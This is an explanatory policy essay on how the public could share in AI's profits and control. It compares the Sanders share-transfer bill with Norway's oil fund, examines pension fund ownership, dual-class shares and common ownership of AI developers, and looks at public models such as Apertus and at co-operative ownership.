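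Suppose a company spends $100 on a field that later brings in $120. With a 50 percent cash-flow tax, the state and the company each contribute $50 and receive $60, so the company still earns 20 percent. If the state instead takes half the shares and contributes nothing, the investors spend $100 and receive $60. Compulsory share transfers like those in the Sanders bill therefore discourage investment in a way that Norway's oil tax mostly doesn't. To copy Norway, the US Treasury would have to help pay for data centres upfront and share any losses.

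Supporters who cite the Oil Fund may also have the wrong Norwegian institution in mind. A Treasury fund that held half of OpenAI would be much more like the Norwegian state's 67 percent stake in Equinor, the country's main oil company. A ministry holds that stake directly. The Oil Fund cannot own Equinor shares because it is not allowed to buy Norwegian securities. It receives the dividends that Equinor pays the state and invests them abroad.

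An AI-only fund would also be riskier. At the end of June 2026, technology made up 32 percent of the Norwegian fund's shares and about 23 percent of the whole fund. If technology shares halved and everything else stayed the same, the Norwegian fund would lose about 12 percent, while an AI-only fund would lose 50 percent. In a real crash other shares would probably fall too, as the bank's scenarios assume. But if AI companies took over much of the economy while workers lost their jobs, an AI-only fund would gain the most just when people needed the money.

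Cash would be another difficulty for a fund of donated AI shares. Norway's fund received 443 billion kroner in dividends, interest and rent in 2025, about 2 percent of its value. It seldom has to sell anything, because oil money usually more than covers the state's withdrawals. A fund of donated shares would have no such inflow, so it might have to sell shares to cover withdrawals.

### Which safeguards could carry over

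Congress could easily copy the spending limits. A cap of 3 percent of the fund's average value over five years would reduce the first payments but make the fund more likely to last. Congress could also require the managers to publish their votes. A 10 percent limit on the fund's share of any company would allow the 5 percent stakes that OpenAI discussed with the government, but not the 50 percent stakes that Sanders wants.

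The government could diversify by selling its AI shares gradually and buying an index of the world's companies. If it sold a fifth of the original shares each year, it would have none left after five years, and regulators would have much less reason to protect the companies that contributed the shares. The public would also give up the votes attached to those shares, as well as most of the extra gain if AI companies did better than other companies.

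Norway's rule against investing at home is harder for the United States to copy because the leading AI companies are American, but it would work for almost any other country. The governments of Kenya and Portugal, for example, cannot make OpenAI hand over shares, but they can buy shares in listed AI companies, as Norway does. They would first need the money, and few countries have oil revenue like Norway's.

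Independence from politicians would also be hard to reproduce. Norway relies on its central bank and on broad agreement between parties for this. The American equivalent of the bank would be the Federal Reserve, but its governors' protection from dismissal might not cover officials who manage shares in AI companies.

Since 2017, Alaskans have received a dividend only if the legislature acts to provide one. Congress could avoid this problem because the federal constitution does not forbid reserving money for a purpose in advance. It could pay an AI dividend under a permanent appropriation, as it does with Social Security pensions. A later Congress could still cut the payments, but only by passing a law.

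## Pension funds as owners of AI companies

Norwegians own about 1 percent of Nvidia through their state fund. Americans probably own a much larger part through retirement accounts. In 2022 retirement accounts held 34 percent of all publicly traded American shares, up from 7 percent in 1965, according to Rosenthal and Mucciolo's *Who's Left to Tax?* (2024). These accounts give savers part of AI companies' profits but almost no influence over the companies.

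### How much savers own

Americans save for retirement in two main ways. In a defined-benefit plan, an employer promises a pension based on salary and years of work, and a fund invests money to pay for it. In a defined-contribution plan, such as a 401(k), each worker has an account and draws on its balance in retirement. Individual retirement accounts work much like a 401(k) without the employer. Defined-benefit plans hold only about a quarter of the stock held in the retirement system.

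Nobody publishes a total for retirement accounts' holdings in AI companies, but it can be roughly estimated. Judging by the value of Norway's stakes, Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft were together worth about $11.9 trillion at the end of June 2026. If retirement accounts owned 34 percent of these companies, as they did of the whole market in 2022, the accounts' shares were worth about $4 trillion. That is nearly $12,000 per American, and more than half the estimated value of the fund that Senator Sanders proposes. The average is misleading, though, because the richest tenth of households own about 87 percent of household stock wealth, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

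Better figures exist for state and local government pension funds. They had $578 billion to $707 billion in AI-related companies, or 9 to 11 percent of their assets, according to an analysis by the pension research group Equable Institute, described in John's *'There is no escaping'* (2026). Nvidia was the largest AI holding, at $47.3 billion. Funds disclose little about their private equity and externally managed shares, according to Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* (2026), so the true total may be higher. Some of the biggest public plans also stood to gain from Anthropic's stock-market listing, according to Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*.

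A teacher with a defined-benefit pension does not get richer when Nvidia's shares rise, because the pension formula stays the same. Most of the gains and losses go to taxpayers. Nvidia's share price fell 47.5 percent between 6 October and 20 November 2026, a period in which Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive. It partly recovered after the board reinstated him. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, held 46 million Nvidia shares in June. If it kept them all, their value fell from about $11 billion to $5.8 billion between those dates. When a fund has less money than it needs for the pensions it owes, governments have to contribute more, often by raising taxes or cutting services.

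Public pension funds already have a $1.13 trillion shortfall. This is a problem for the Sanders bill, which would halve existing shareholders' stakes in AI businesses. If the levy applied in full to every company on Equable's list, the funds would lose at least $289 billion and their shortfall would grow by about a quarter.

Most workers with a 401(k) never decided to invest in AI. Their employer enrolled them in a default fund, which typically follows a stock index and buys more of a company as its market value grows. The ten largest companies made up about 19 percent of the S&P 500 index in 2015 and nearly 41 percent in 2025, according to ProMarket's *Your 401k Is Propping Up the AI Bubble* (2026). Nasdaq also changed its rules so that a newly listed company as large as SpaceX can join the Nasdaq 100 after only 15 trading days, as Choe (2026) explains in *You can ignore AI giants like SpaceX,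 but your 401(k) won't*.

ProMarket argues that this arrangement gives millions of people a reason to oppose antitrust enforcement, since breaking up a technology giant could reduce their retirement savings. The danger is real, but a break-up does not necessarily destroy value, and index funds, like Norway's fund, would own shares in all the resulting companies. Households with small accounts might also gain more from lower prices than they lose on their shares.

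### Who votes the shares

When a worker puts money into an index fund, the fund owns the shares and its manager votes them. American investment companies such as Vanguard and BlackRock hold about a third of US corporate shares, according to the Investment Company Institute's *The United States at 250*. Large public pension funds often vote their own shares, but they rarely hold enough to affect the result. CalPERS, for example, owns 46 million Nvidia shares, about 0.2 percent of the company.

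The law also limits what trustees may vote for. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 requires the trustees of private-sector plans to act solely in the interest of members and their beneficiaries. The Supreme Court said in 2014 that this means their financial interest. State laws impose similar duties on public funds. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas ruled that American Airlines had been disloyal to its employees by letting BlackRock's environmental and social aims influence their retirement plan, though he later awarded no damages.

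A trustee who wants an AI company to delay a dangerous model therefore needs a financial reason, and the trustee of a diversified fund may have one. Suppose a fund has 5 percent of its money in an AI developer and 95 percent in other companies. A safety test that made the developer 2 percent less valuable would cost the fund 0.1 percent. The fund would still gain overall if the test made its other holdings just over 0.1 percent more valuable, for example by preventing cyberattacks. The trustee would have to make a convincing case for that gain, which is much harder to estimate than the loss.

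### Founders' extra votes

Even if all pension funds voted together, they could not outvote the founders of some AI companies. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten and its Class C shares carry none. Class B shares make up 6.9 percent of the company's shares but carry 58.9 percent of the votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control about 53 percent of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61 percent at Meta.

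Anthropic went further when it listed in November 2026. Its seven co-founders jointly control a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits but keeps 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, no matter how many other shares Anthropic issues. Another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees, elect a majority of the board. Amazon and Google mainly hold non-voting shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Their votes would matter if the founders failed to reach a majority, because the Class F share would then follow the public vote.

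Of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 41 percent had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 percent of those that listed over the previous 45 years.

Supporters say founders with secure control can plan for the long term. At Anthropic, the founders and the trust could also resist investors who wanted the company to release models sooner. Savers may not lose money from having fewer votes. The finance professor Jay Ritter found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. The special shares may not be the cause, since founders of the most promising companies can most easily insist on them.

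### The AI votes of 2026

In 2026 investors voted on at least ten AI-related shareholder proposals at the annual meetings of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. All failed, with average support of 7.6 percent, down from 9.8 percent in 2025 and 21.4 percent in 2024, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. The last column below estimates what Alphabet's result would have been without the ten-vote shares.

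| Company | Proposal | Support | Without ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet | Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta | Report on the risks of using outside data for AI | 10.2% | No estimate |
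| Amazon | Report on how data centres affect its climate goals | 18.4% | No such shares |

One of these proposals came from the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, which wanted Alphabet's audit committee to oversee AI. Alphabet replied that it had created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025.

The founders' votes decided the outcome of a different proposal, which would have given every Alphabet share one vote. It received 3.85 billion votes in favour and 8.50 billion against. If all 8.36 billion Class B votes were cast against it, only about 0.15 billion other votes were, and nearly 96 percent of the votes outside Class B were in favour. A similar proposal at Meta also failed, despite majority support among outside investors.

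Outside investors evidently want equal votes, but most of them opposed the AI proposals, so abolishing founders' shares would not by itself have passed any of the Alphabet proposals in the table. The investors who opposed them were not necessarily indifferent to AI's risks, since some may have thought the proposals badly written or unnecessary.

### Letting savers direct the votes

Vanguard, one of the largest managers of index funds, has been trying to give savers more influence since 2023 through its Investor Choice programme. Investors pick a general voting policy rather than voting on each proposal, and Vanguard votes their portion of the fund's shares accordingly. The programme now covers 32 funds holding nearly $4 trillion and is open to nearly 22 million investors, according to Vanguard's *Investor Choice*. Vanguard added its $1.5 trillion S&P 500 fund in February (Vanguard 2026).

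Few people have used Vanguard's option to choose a voting policy so far. ESG Today's *Vanguard Finds ESG Voting Policy by Far the Most Popular Choice* reports just over 82,000 participants in 2025, about twice as many as the year before. In workplace plans, the employer usually chooses, so a worker with a 401(k) may still have no say.

Savers in Vanguard's investor voting program have not formed a bloc against management. In 2024, 43 percent chose Vanguard's own policy, 30 percent chose to follow company boards and 24 percent chose a policy that favours environmental and social proposals, according to ESG Dive. If these funds held 5 percent of a company's votes, savers with a tenth of the money took part, and a quarter of that money followed the environmental and social policy, that policy would direct about 0.1 percent of the company's votes. InvestmentNews' *Vanguard investor program fails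 to rock proxy votes* also found little effect on the totals. Wider participation could help management, because a fund manager that now votes a large block of shares together would have to split it.

### How common ownership might weaken competition

Index funds own shares in nearly all large companies, including direct competitors. Investors in private AI developers increasingly back competitors too. Venture capital firms used to avoid backing rivals, but Sequoia Capital, an early investor in OpenAI, was expected to join Anthropic's funding round in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026). Almost a third of Anthropic's investors also backed OpenAI at that time, NDTV reports.

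If Anthropic cuts its price and takes a customer from OpenAI, an investor with equal stakes in both gains little and may lose, because the customer now pays less. Such an investor would prefer both companies to keep their prices high. The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop published a way to measure this in 2000. They assumed that managers try to please their owners and give the most weight to those with the most control. The weight that company 1's managers give to company 2's profit is then:

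*w*₁₂ = Σ (control of 1 × stake in 2) / Σ (control of 1 × stake in 1)

Each sum runs over all of company 1's owners. For two companies with market shares *s*₁ and *s*₂, the modified concentration index is:

*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₁*s*₂(*w*₁₂ + *w*₂₁)

The first two terms are the ordinary Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is 5,000 for two equal rivals. Suppose one fund owns half of each company, and each company's other half belongs to its own separate investor. If control matches ownership, the top of the fraction for company 1 is 0.5 × 0.5 for the fund and 0.5 × 0 for the other investor, which add up to 0.25. The bottom is 0.5 × 0.5 for each of them, which adds up to 0.5. The weight is therefore 0.5, so company 1's managers treat a dollar of their rival's profit as worth 50 cents. The same is true at company 2, so the modified index is 5,000 + 2,500 × (0.5 + 0.5), or 7,500.

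The result depends heavily on who the other owners are.

| Fund's stake in each company | Other owners of each company | Weight on rival's profit | Modified index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | One investor with 50% | 0.50 | 7,500 |
| 5% | One investor with 95% | 0.003 | 5,014 |
| 5% | 9,500 investors with 0.01% each | 0.96 | 9,817 |

The last row is hard to believe because it counts two companies as almost a monopoly when one fund owns 5 percent of each, even though the small investors could easily outvote the fund if they acted together. The formula gives scattered owners almost no influence. That may be realistic for routine decisions, but it probably exaggerates the power of an index fund that rarely speaks to managers about prices.

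### The dispute over airline fares

José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu tested the theory on American airlines in a 2018 study. The same few fund managers were among the largest shareholders of several airlines. Because different airlines compete on different routes, common ownership varied by route. They compared fares from 2001 to 2014 and estimated that common ownership made tickets 3 to 7 percent more expensive. They also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another large fund manager. Fares rose more on the routes where the purchase increased common ownership most.

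Other economists soon challenged the study. The modified index includes market shares, which can change along with fares for reasons unrelated to shareholders. If an airline becomes more popular on a route, for example, its market share and prices may both rise. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone found in 2022 that the link with fares came from the market shares in the index, not from who owned or controlled the airlines. O'Brien himself had co-written an earlier study that found no evidence of higher fares. Katharina Lewellen and Michelle Lowry argued that research based on mergers between fund managers had attributed effects of the 2008 financial crisis to common ownership.

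Research on other industries is also divided. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson found that American breakfast cereal companies set prices as if they were maximizing only their own profits. But Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Schmalz found that executives' pay depends less on their company's performance where common ownership is greater. Such pay could weaken competition even if no fund manager ever mentioned prices. The theory that common ownership raises prices is plausible, but the evidence for it is too weak to justify breaking up index funds.

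### A fund that owns part of every AI developer

These studies concern investors who own a few percent of each company. The Sanders bill would create a fund that owned half of every large AI business, so the effect could be much stronger. If the fund owned half of each of five equal developers, and a different investor owned the other half of each, the ordinary index would be 2,000 and the modified index 6,000. The bill forbids the fund from using its votes to coordinate rivals, but managers who knew that their largest shareholder also owned half of every competitor might compete less hard without anyone telling them to.

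The modified index depends on how much control the fund has. If its shares had no votes, it would have no weight in managers' decisions and the index would stay at 2,000. Founders' shares with extra votes have a similar effect. Page and Brin can ignore a shareholder who wants Google to compete less aggressively with OpenAI, just as they can ignore a proposal on AI safety.

In 2017, Eric Posner, Fiona Scott Morton and Glen Weyl proposed that large investors in a concentrated industry should own no more than 1 percent of it, unless they invest in only one company or remain entirely passive. This is far stricter than Norway's limit of 10 percent of the votes in a company. A public fund that invested in only one developer would avoid common ownership, but it would give the government a reason to favour that developer over others.

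Common ownership could also make AI safer. In the race between five developers discussed earlier, an investor with equal stakes in all five would not care who finished first and would want them all to be careful. But the investor would have little interest in price competition, so the safer AI could cost the public more.

Investors who pressed every AI developer to slow down could face an antitrust suit. In 2024 Texas and other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, accusing them of using their shares in competing coal companies to cut coal production for the sake of the climate. American law exempts investors who buy shares "solely for investment" from part of its merger rules, but not if they use the shares to lessen competition. The Justice Department and the FTC backed the states on several points of law, and in August 2025 a judge let most of the case proceed, according to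 Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025).

Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. It also promised to expand its Investor Choice programme, according to ESG Dive, and not to threaten to sell shares to change companies' behaviour, according to NYU Stern's *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026). The other two managers are still fighting the case. A pension fund that asked all the leading AI developers for the same pause would take a similar legal risk, even if its motive was to protect its members' savings.

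### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Swedish trade unions once tried to turn collective share ownership into control. From the 1950s, the country's main union confederation sought equal pay for equal work, regardless of how profitable the employer was. This held down wages at the most profitable companies and left their shareholders with extra profits. In response, the confederation's economist Rudolf Meidner and two colleagues proposed in 1975 that companies above a certain size issue new shares each year worth 20 percent of their profits and give them to funds run by the unions. The companies would keep their cash, but the funds would own a growing part of each company.

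If a company's yearly profit is a fraction *r* of its value before the new issue, the funds' share after *n* years is:

1 − 1 / (1 + 0.2*r*)ⁿ

The funds would own half the company after about 35 years at a profit rate of 10 percent, or after about 18 years at 20 percent. They would spend the income from their shares on things like training and on buying more shares, and would not sell shares or pay dividends to individual workers.

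The union congress approved the plan in June 1976. Three months later the Social Democrats lost power after more than four decades in government, though nuclear power was also a major issue in the election. Party leaders had never been enthusiastic about the funds, and over the next few years they and the unions weakened the plan considerably. The Social Democrats returned to office in 1982. In October 1983 about 75,000 people, many of them business owners, marched against the funds in Stockholm. Parliament passed the law that December.

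The Swedish law set up five regional funds as part of the pension system. It financed them with a tax on high profits and a small payroll charge, so companies paid cash instead of issuing shares. The funds then bought shares on the stock market. No fund could hold more than 8 percent of the votes in a listed company, and the contributions were to end in 1990. By then the funds owned only a few percent of the Swedish stock market. A centre-right government abolished them after winning the 1991 election, and much of their money went to research foundations.

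Meidner's plan threatened a small group of owners with the eventual loss of their companies, and they organised and paid for a long campaign against it. Workers had less reason to defend it, because none of them would receive a share or a yearly payment. Many voters also disliked the idea of union officials controlling most large companies. The compromise lost the support of people who wanted workers to have real power but did not win over opponents, who feared that a later government would expand the funds.

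Alaska's dividend gave residents a personal reason to protect their fund, and the yearly payments in the Sanders bill could do the same. But Sanders wants AI companies to hand over half their shares at once, and Swedish owners defeated Meidner's plan even though it would have given them decades to adjust.

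## Co-operatives and publicly owned AI

Governments and citizens could also build their own AI, rather than gradually take over existing companies as Sweden's unions tried to do. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders recommended this in an essay on Schneier on Security in June 2026, about a week after Senator Bernie Sanders called for the public to own half of each large AI company. They share the senator's two aims, spreading AI's profits and influencing how it develops, but would pursue them separately. They would spread the profits through taxes, such as a levy on data centres' energy use, which Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed. To influence AI's development, governments would build and run their own models, which the essay calls an "AI Public Option".

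Private companies would stay in business, but they would have to match the public model or lose customers to it. Schneier and his co-author prefer a public model to a stock fund because a government that owns shares in a company gains when the company avoids regulation. They cite Norway, where they think dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy. A public model would not give officials that motive to leave companies unregulated, though they might still favour their own product.

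In 1932 Franklin Roosevelt similarly described public power as a "yardstick" for judging private electricity companies' rates. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company created the next year, soon offered towns much lower rates than private generators charged, according to Jeter, Thomas and Wells (2018), in *Democracy and Dysfunction*. Customers could compare public and private electricity on price alone, but AI models also differ in quality, so a cheap public model puts little pressure on private ones unless it is nearly as good.

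### Apertus

Schneier and his co-author use Apertus as their main example. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released this language model in September 2025. Unlike most developers of open-weight models, the Apertus team publishes its code and training data along with the model. The training data excludes websites that have opted out of AI training, and about 40 percent of it is in languages other than English.

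The team trained Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano that scientists also use for work such as climate simulation. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that training the largest version took about three months and more than 6 million GPU hours. A GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour. The computers OpenAI used in December 2025 could supply 6 million GPU hours in about three and a half hours.

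Renting the chips at $2.50 an hour would have cost about $15 million. Swissinfo's *Fact and fiction about the Swiss AI model Apertus* reports that the next round of training will get 20 million francs ($25 million) in federal funding, or a little over two francs per Swiss resident, plus time on the Alps supercomputer.

People had downloaded Apertus more than 4 million times by September 2026, but downloads are a poor measure of use. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the project's community lead knew of at least 70 deployments. The canton of Ticino runs Apertus on its own systems to translate sensitive documents, and a Singaporean project has adapted it for Southeast Asian languages. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, has tested Apertus but not used it for clients. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, did better in Liip's tests but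 still lagged behind commercial models in staying faithful to the sources it was given.

An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", according to CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre. So Apertus is useful to organisations that need to inspect a model or keep their data at home, but it is too weak to hold down OpenAI's or Anthropic's prices. Open-weight models from China probably do more to hold those prices down.

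Lack of computing power explains only part of the gap. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU hours for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024, less than half as many as Apertus, and V3 was much stronger. DeepSeek used a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the model for each word. Martin Jaggi, another leader of the Swiss project, told the IT company ti&m that the next new Apertus model would use this design too. He expected it towards the end of 2026, but by September the official roadmap listed Apertus 2.0 for 2027. Apertus also performed somewhat worse because of the limits on its training data, which a better design would not remove.

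### Shared public computing

Some governments provide computing power and let researchers decide what to build. The largest such American scheme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply for time on computers belonging to universities, federal agencies and companies. MeriTalk reports that the pilot has supported more than 800 projects. It was due to expire in January 2026, but the NSF is making it permanent and in September announced a centre to run it. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* puts the award for the centre at $35 million.

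California planned a more independent system. A state law of September 2025 calls for CalCompute, "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", preferably within the University of California, according to the text on Counsel Stack. But the legislature did not fund it, and the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, said in spring 2026 that it was still waiting for an appropriation. Without one, the state cannot form the 14-member group meant to design CalCompute. The group's report is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, the official listing, showed nothing filed by August.

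The table compares these resources with OpenAI's. It counts each chip in the main part of Alps as one H100, which is roughly right for AI training.

| Computing resource | H100 equivalents | Share of OpenAI's total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1,740,000 | 100% |
| Alps | about 10,750 | 0.6% |
| NAIRR pilot | about 5,000 | 0.3% |
| CalCompute | None yet | 0% |

The NAIRR figure is an estimate from the UC CalCompute Coalition, which calls that amount insufficient for national needs. If 800 projects shared 5,000 chips equally, each would have about six. A university group can do useful experiments with six chips, but training a model the size of Apertus on them would take more than a century.

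### Data co-operatives

A data co-operative needs far less computing power. MIDATA, a Swiss co-operative, lets people store health data in personal accounts and choose which research projects may use it. Start-ups and research groups can connect their apps to the platform. Account holders who live in Switzerland can also join the co-operative. According to MIDATA's *Become a member*, members vote on the co-operative's articles of association, board and auditors. Account holders who don't join control only their own data.

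Pooling data gives people bargaining power. If a developer wants 100,000 patients' records to train a diagnostic model, one patient's refusal makes no difference, but a co-operative representing all of them could insist that public hospitals get the model at cost. It could also ask for money, but $1 million would come to only $10 per member. Members would gain more from setting conditions than from selling access. They would have to set those conditions before training, because removing one person's influence from a finished model is very difficult.

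*Data Cooperatives* (2025) recommends data cooperatives as a democratic alternative to data collection by large companies. These cooperatives suit medical records better than web pages, which developers can copy without asking anyone.

### How federal loans built the electric co-operatives

Co-operatives have little track record in AI, but rural Americans have owned electricity companies together for about 90 years. In the early 1930s, about 90 percent of urban areas had reliable electricity, compared with 10 percent of rural communities. Private utilities doubted that lines to scattered farms would be profitable. When the new Rural Electrification Administration (REA) offered them loans in 1935, they proposed connecting 247,000 farms, though more than 5 million had no power. The agency turned to co-operatives to reach the rest.

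The REA lent them the full cost of building their lines at about 3 percent interest, when private loans would have cost at least 6 percent, according to Jeter and colleagues. It also found cheaper ways to build. Private companies had predicted costs of up to $2,000 a mile, but the REA reported costs as low as $872 by the end of the decade.

If three farms had shared a mile of line and repaid the loan in equal instalments over 25 years, each would have paid about $52 a year on the private companies' terms and about $17 on the REA's.

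Farmers had no experience of running a utility, so the REA drafted model state laws and provided lawyers, engineers and auditors. It could also veto a co-operative's choice of manager. By 1956, 96 percent of American farms had electricity. Borrowers defaulted on less than 1 percent of the loans, so the programme cost taxpayers little. The government had considerable power over the co-operatives as their lender, though it never took shares in them.

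### How members share the surplus and vote

An electric co-operative normally credits its surplus to members in proportion to what they paid for power. It keeps this money, known as capital credits, to invest in the network and refunds it later. A household that paid 0.01 percent of all bills would get a $200 credit from a $2 million surplus. If the credit is refunded 20 years later without interest, its present value is about $91 at a 4 percent discount rate. Members are in effect giving the co-operative an interest-free loan. By January 2017 American electric co-operatives held $55 billion of members' equity, or nearly $2,900 per member. Some have been slow to refund credits, and members have sued.

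Each member is supposed to have one vote, but many co-operatives allow one vote per electricity meter, as Smith (2026) explains in *Empowering the Energy Transition in Rural Electric Cooperatives*. Four people who share a meter have one vote between them, and a business with several meters may have several votes.

Few co-operative members vote. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* (2016) found from federal data for 2006 to 2011 that turnout was below 10 percent at more than 70 percent of electric co-operatives. Turnout was lowest at large suburban co-operatives and reached 31 percent on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, one of the highest rates in the country. Turnout is also low at other kinds of co-operative. Kenkel's *How Democratic is Your Cooperative?* cites an average participation rate of just over 6 percent, compared with about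 21 percent in municipal elections.

Some members probably abstain because they are satisfied. The chair of Kauai's board said turnout rises when electricity is expensive or an issue is contentious. Many others don't know that they are owners. In a Texas poll from the late 1940s, two-thirds of members didn't know, perhaps because the money had come from the government.

Low turnout makes it easy for directors to choose their own successors. *Grassroots Democracies?* describes the 2021 board election at Rappahannock Electric Cooperative in Virginia, where 3,613 members voted for Roddy Mitchell, more than twice as many as for anyone else. The board held 6,049 proxies, votes that members had signed over, and gave them to the third-place candidate, who won. The co-operative had offered prizes such as an iPad to encourage members to send in proxies, and it counted blank forms as votes for the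 board to use.

Boards also often differ from their members in race and gender. Smith cites a 2021 study of 313 co-operatives in twelve southern states, where 93 percent of directors were white, compared with 56 percent of the population. ACORN International's *Beyond Backward* (2022) identified no women on the boards of 270 co-operatives, 30 percent of the national total.

These failures have few outside checks. Most states leave co-operatives largely alone on the theory that members will regulate them, and in 2020 only seven states could fully regulate co-operatives' service. Jeter and colleagues suggest making it easier for other companies to take over badly run co-operatives, or giving a federal agency more power to supervise them. They quote an estimate that mergers among the smallest co-operatives could save each customer at least $220 a year, but directors who would lose their seats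 have little reason to arrange them.

Some co-operatives have improved without a takeover. NineStar Connect in Indiana introduced early and online voting, and 1,700 members voted in 2021, three times its previous record but still only about 10 percent of its membership. Jackson Energy in Kentucky banned proxies after a challenger lost in 2009, and four years later a newcomer defeated a sitting director. A new AI co-operative could adopt both rules from the start, along with fixed dates for refunding surpluses.

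### Which layers of AI suit co-operatives

Capital requirements rule out some layers. The figures below are rough estimates that assume a price of $30,000 per H100 for the frontier developer and $40,000 per chip, including the building and network, for a smaller data centre.

| Layer | Capital needed | Fit for a co-operative |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing | Tens of billions of dollars per advanced factory | Poor |
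| Frontier models | About $52 billion for as many chips as OpenAI uses | Poor |
| Electricity | Hundreds of millions for a large power plant | Proven, though for homes and farms |
| Shared computing | About $40 million for 1,000 chips | Good for universities and hospitals |
| Adapted open-weight models and applications | Thousands to a few million dollars | Good |
| Data | Mainly software, security and staff | Good where the data is private |

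Members also need to want roughly the same thing. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann, whose work Jeter and colleagues use, argues that customer ownership can protect people from a monopoly more cheaply than regulation can, but works best when customers have similar interests, as households buying electricity do. Universities that need chip time have similar enough interests, but users of a general chatbot might agree on little besides price.

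AI users can also leave a co-operative more easily than electricity customers can. A household that dislikes its electric co-operative would have to move house to leave it, so a bad board can survive for decades. Users of a co-operative chatbot could switch to a private one in minutes. That would discipline the board but make it hard to raise money for equipment that takes years to pay off.

### Raising money without giving up control

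A co-operative that sold ordinary voting shares to investors would soon stop being a co-operative. It can instead raise money by borrowing, keeping part of its surplus, charging members to join or selling investors non-voting shares. Investors do accept non-voting shares; Amazon and Google, for example, hold mostly non-voting shares in Anthropic. But investors expect growth that a co-operative run at cost could not offer.

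Co-operatives can also combine to own larger organisations. The Nation's *Economic Democracy and the Billion-Dollar Co-op* reports that local electric co-operatives jointly own larger ones that run power plants, as well as banks that finance new projects. In return, members make long commitments. One member, NineStar, must buy 95 percent of its power from its supplier co-operative until 2060, even if cheaper or cleaner power becomes available, and a contract that long would be reckless in AI.

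AI chips are harder to finance than power lines because they go out of date quickly. A borrower who repays $1,000 over 25 years at 3 percent pays about $57 a year. Over five years, a reasonable working life for an AI chip, the payment is about $218 a year at the same rate. Cheap federal loans would therefore help AI co-operatives much less than they helped farmers, and the government would have to lend again every few years.

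Some projects would still be affordable. Suppose 200 universities, hospitals and city governments borrowed $40 million on those five-year terms and bought 1,000 chips. Each member would pay about $44,000 a year, plus its share of electricity and staff costs. If the chips were busy 70 percent of the time, they would provide about 6.1 million GPU hours a year, about as many as it took to train the largest Apertus model. If each member had one vote, the co-operative would probably need a rule for dividing chip time, because a large university might want far more than a small hospital.

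### Objections and replies

Cost is the most common complaint. SwissCommunity's *Apertus* quotes the journalist François Pilet, who mocked the universities for spending ten million francs on "a modern art performance". The sum is tiny by the industry's standards, but Apertus also uses a significant share of Switzerland's public AI computing, which other scientists want. Countries could share the burden, and Jaggi wants more international co-operation on expensive chips. But ten countries, each with a machine like Alps, would together have about 6 percent of the computing power that OpenAI had in December 2025.

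A cheaper option is to run an existing open-weight model on public computers. Users would keep their data away from private companies, and taxpayers would not have to fund training. But only the original developer would know what data the model was trained on. A model like Apertus is worth the extra money mainly where that knowledge matters, as in medical research, or where commercial developers neglect a language.

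Public bodies and co-operatives may also decide too slowly for an industry in which two years is a very long time to be behind. Members do not have to vote on technical decisions, though. When the Apertus team needed more chips to meet its deadlines, the engineers at Alps temporarily reassigned some from other work. Many public uses also don't need the newest model. Ticino's migration office, for example, needs accurate, confidential translation and would gain little from a model that can prove theorems.

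The risk of political control is harder to dismiss, because a government could tilt its model's answers or cut off its money. As California showed, a legislature can easily announce a public cloud without funding it. Openness protects users from some of this, since anyone can inspect Apertus's training data, and its licence lets them keep using and changing the versions already released. A co-operative would be further from politicians, but Rappahannock's example suggests that this might not reassure its members.

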